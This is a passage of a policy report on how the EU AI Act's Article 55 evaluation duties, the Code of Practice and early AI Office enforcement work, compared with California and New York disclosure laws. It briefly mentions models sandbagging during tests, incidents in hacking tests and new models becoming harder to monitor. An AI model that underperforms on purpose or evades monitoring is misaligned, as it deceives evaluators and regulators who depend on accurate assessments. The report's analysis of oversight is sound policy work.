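The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page lists the extra duties. Developers must evaluate the model, which includes attacking it to find weaknesses and documenting the results. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against hackers.

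The evaluations have to follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but such protocols only partly exist. The Network has a guide for tests that software can grade, but researchers who run biology uplift trials still disagree about whom to compare.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026, postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The amending law, which appears in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

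| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in listed uses, such as recruitment (postponed) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products (postponed) |

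### What the AI Office can demand

According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself either when the developer's answers are not enough to judge compliance or when the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its panel of scientific advisers.

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can ask for a model's weights, its source code and everything the developer's own employees can see. It can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the company can't record the test questions and prepare its next model for them. CAISSI has no known right to any of this for an American model.

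Refusing access is itself an offence. The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", so a developer could challenge the requirement if the test was weak. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn without meeting that condition, although the measure must still be necessary and appropriate.

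In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. The effect would resemble the American suspension of Fable 5, but the Commission would first need a preliminary finding that the company had broken the Act. Before fining a company, the Commission must give it at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel the fine.

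The July amendments added a power for inspectors to enter offices, copy records and question staff. It applies to AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. It covers only premises inside the EU, so inspectors could search an office in Dublin but not a laboratory in San Francisco.

### The Code of Practice and its rules for testers

The Act leaves most of the method to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The Code's Safety and Security chapter covers four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation.

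Companies that sign the chapter promise state-of-the-art elicitation. They have to try at least as hard as a realistic attacker would to draw out the model's capabilities, using prompting, tools, extra computing and further training, and reduce the chance that the model is sandbagging. Testers should get suitable access, which may include the model's internal activity and a version with the fewest safeguards.

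The chapter gives 20 working days as an example of enough time to evaluate most risks. That is much longer than the week in which the US and UK institutes assessed Kimi K3, but it would not be enough for a hands-on biology trial like Active Site's, which ran for eight weeks.

Companies also agree to use independent external evaluators unless the new model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through a full assessment, or they search early and find nobody qualified, for example after a public call lasting 20 working days. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

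The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it could also be a loophole. A company that offers poor access or insists on controlling publication may well find no evaluator willing to do the work, and so qualify for the exception, especially if good evaluators accept only the AI Evaluator Forum's terms. The AI Office could close much of this loophole by asking to see the offer that evaluators turned down.

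The results go into a report that the AI Office normally receives by the time the model reaches the European market. The report includes any external evaluators' reports, or the reasons there are none, and random samples of what the model was asked and how it answered. Requiring these samples is useful because testers found many of the faults in the joint exercises by reading transcripts. Companies publish only summaries, and only where these are needed to assess or reduce a risk.

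Signatories also run lighter tests at set points during development, so some checking happens well before release.

### Who signed, and why it helps them

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were on the European Commission's first list of the Code's signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. None of the big Chinese developers was on the list. The Commission later wrote on its AI Act help site that most of the relevant companies had signed.

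Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties in Article 55 apply whether or not a company signs. A signatory can point to the Code to show that it complies, while a company that hasn't signed, such as Meta, has to demonstrate another adequate way of complying. The Commission also takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. However, signing doesn't create a legal presumption that the company is complying. Only a formal European standard can do that, to the extent that it covers the duty in question.

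### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office prefers to begin with informal talks, which it calls technical compliance dialogues. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

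In October, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents in hacking tests, including questions about "external evaluation". The EU AI Office had found that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The Office later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

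On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because they happened during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they go on the market, but Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that "may stem from the development" of a model. The companies' defence looks weakest for any model that was already on the market when the incident happened. If they win on unreleased models, the Act will have little force before release, when some of the most worrying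 behaviour has appeared.

The Office is still building the capacity to test models. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help, including tests for biological, hacking and loss-of-control risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as the adviser who will support the Office's testing, alongside a scientific panel of 60 experts. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain considered the Office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The July amendments include a promise of "adequate resources" for the Office but no specific sum.

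### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mostly require disclosure, and neither lets the state demand a model and test it. Their main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, these companies must publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments and say how far third parties were involved. A company can comply by truthfully reporting that no outsider took part. It must also send the state summaries of its risk assessments for internal use. The 30-day window in Executive Order 14409 doesn't cover internal use. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments have brought it close to SB 53 and removed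 a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident in New York and usually 15 days in California. Fines reach $1 million per violation in California, and $3 million for repeat violations in New York.

### What legal force can and can't fix

A legal duty works well for three of the decisions that a voluntary scheme leaves to the company. A developer that sells in Europe can't lawfully refuse an evaluation, offer a restricted version when the Commission has asked for the full one, or ignore an order that follows. Under the Code, the company still chooses and hires its own evaluators, but the Commission can appoint others. The duty hardly changes what is published, because the Act protects trade secrets and other confidential information in what developers hand over.

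Better access can also improve the tests. An evaluator with the weights could check for sandbagging by training the model further, which METR couldn't do in October. But legal powers can't make fifteen simulated networks resemble a real hospital, and poor validity would also weaken enforcement. If the Commission used the invented hospital test as evidence, the developer could point to its wide margin of error and to the other way of counting successes.

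Finding qualified testers will probably be harder than obtaining the models. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it has to consider any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. This rule is reasonable, and such contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert, but many of the people with the most experience of testing frontier models got it by working with the companies that make them.

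The Office has too few testers of its own, so it has to rely largely on what developers report. Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders on this problem. Its signatories argue that the most demanding duties depend on companies' self-declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing use and evaluation results. They are right to prioritise this, because the right to check a company's figures is of little use if nobody has the time or skill to do it.

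A developer can also stay outside the law by not offering its model in Europe. The European Commission's *General FAQ*, however, counts even internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that only writes code for a chatbot sold in Europe might therefore be covered, although the company would surely contest this. A model that a company uses only for research in California probably isn't covered.

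### Fixing immature methods in law

A common objection to compulsory evaluation is that the law will lock in today's methods while the science is still changing. Suppose a statute from early 2025 had required developers to test their models on expert-level hacking puzzles. A year later, Mythos Preview was solving most of them, and evaluators had moved on to whole simulated networks. Developers would still have to pay for the old test, and some might do little other testing.

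Defenders of the EU's approach reply that the Act doesn't specify any tests. It refers to the state of the art and leaves the details to the Code, which can change without a vote in the European Parliament. This is a good answer to the worry about the statute, but the EU's record gives less reason to think that codes are quick. The Code took more than nine months from the drafters' first meeting to publication and missed its deadline. The July amendments to the Act took about eight months from proposal to entry into force. Revising a code should be faster than writing a new one, but companies that dislike the revised version could decline to sign it.

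The risk of outdated methods will grow once Europe has a formal standard for these evaluations. Because following the standard would bring a presumption of compliance, a company would have a legal reason to keep using the published method even after evaluators find a better one. Such standards can also be slow to arrive. The Commission's original proposal to delay the high-risk rules made the delay depend on whether the standards for those rules were ready. The safest things to put in a standard are the practices that change least, such as keeping tuning tasks separate from scored ones, reporting every setting and letting outsiders read the transcripts. The tasks themselves could go in an annex that the AI Office updates as models improve.
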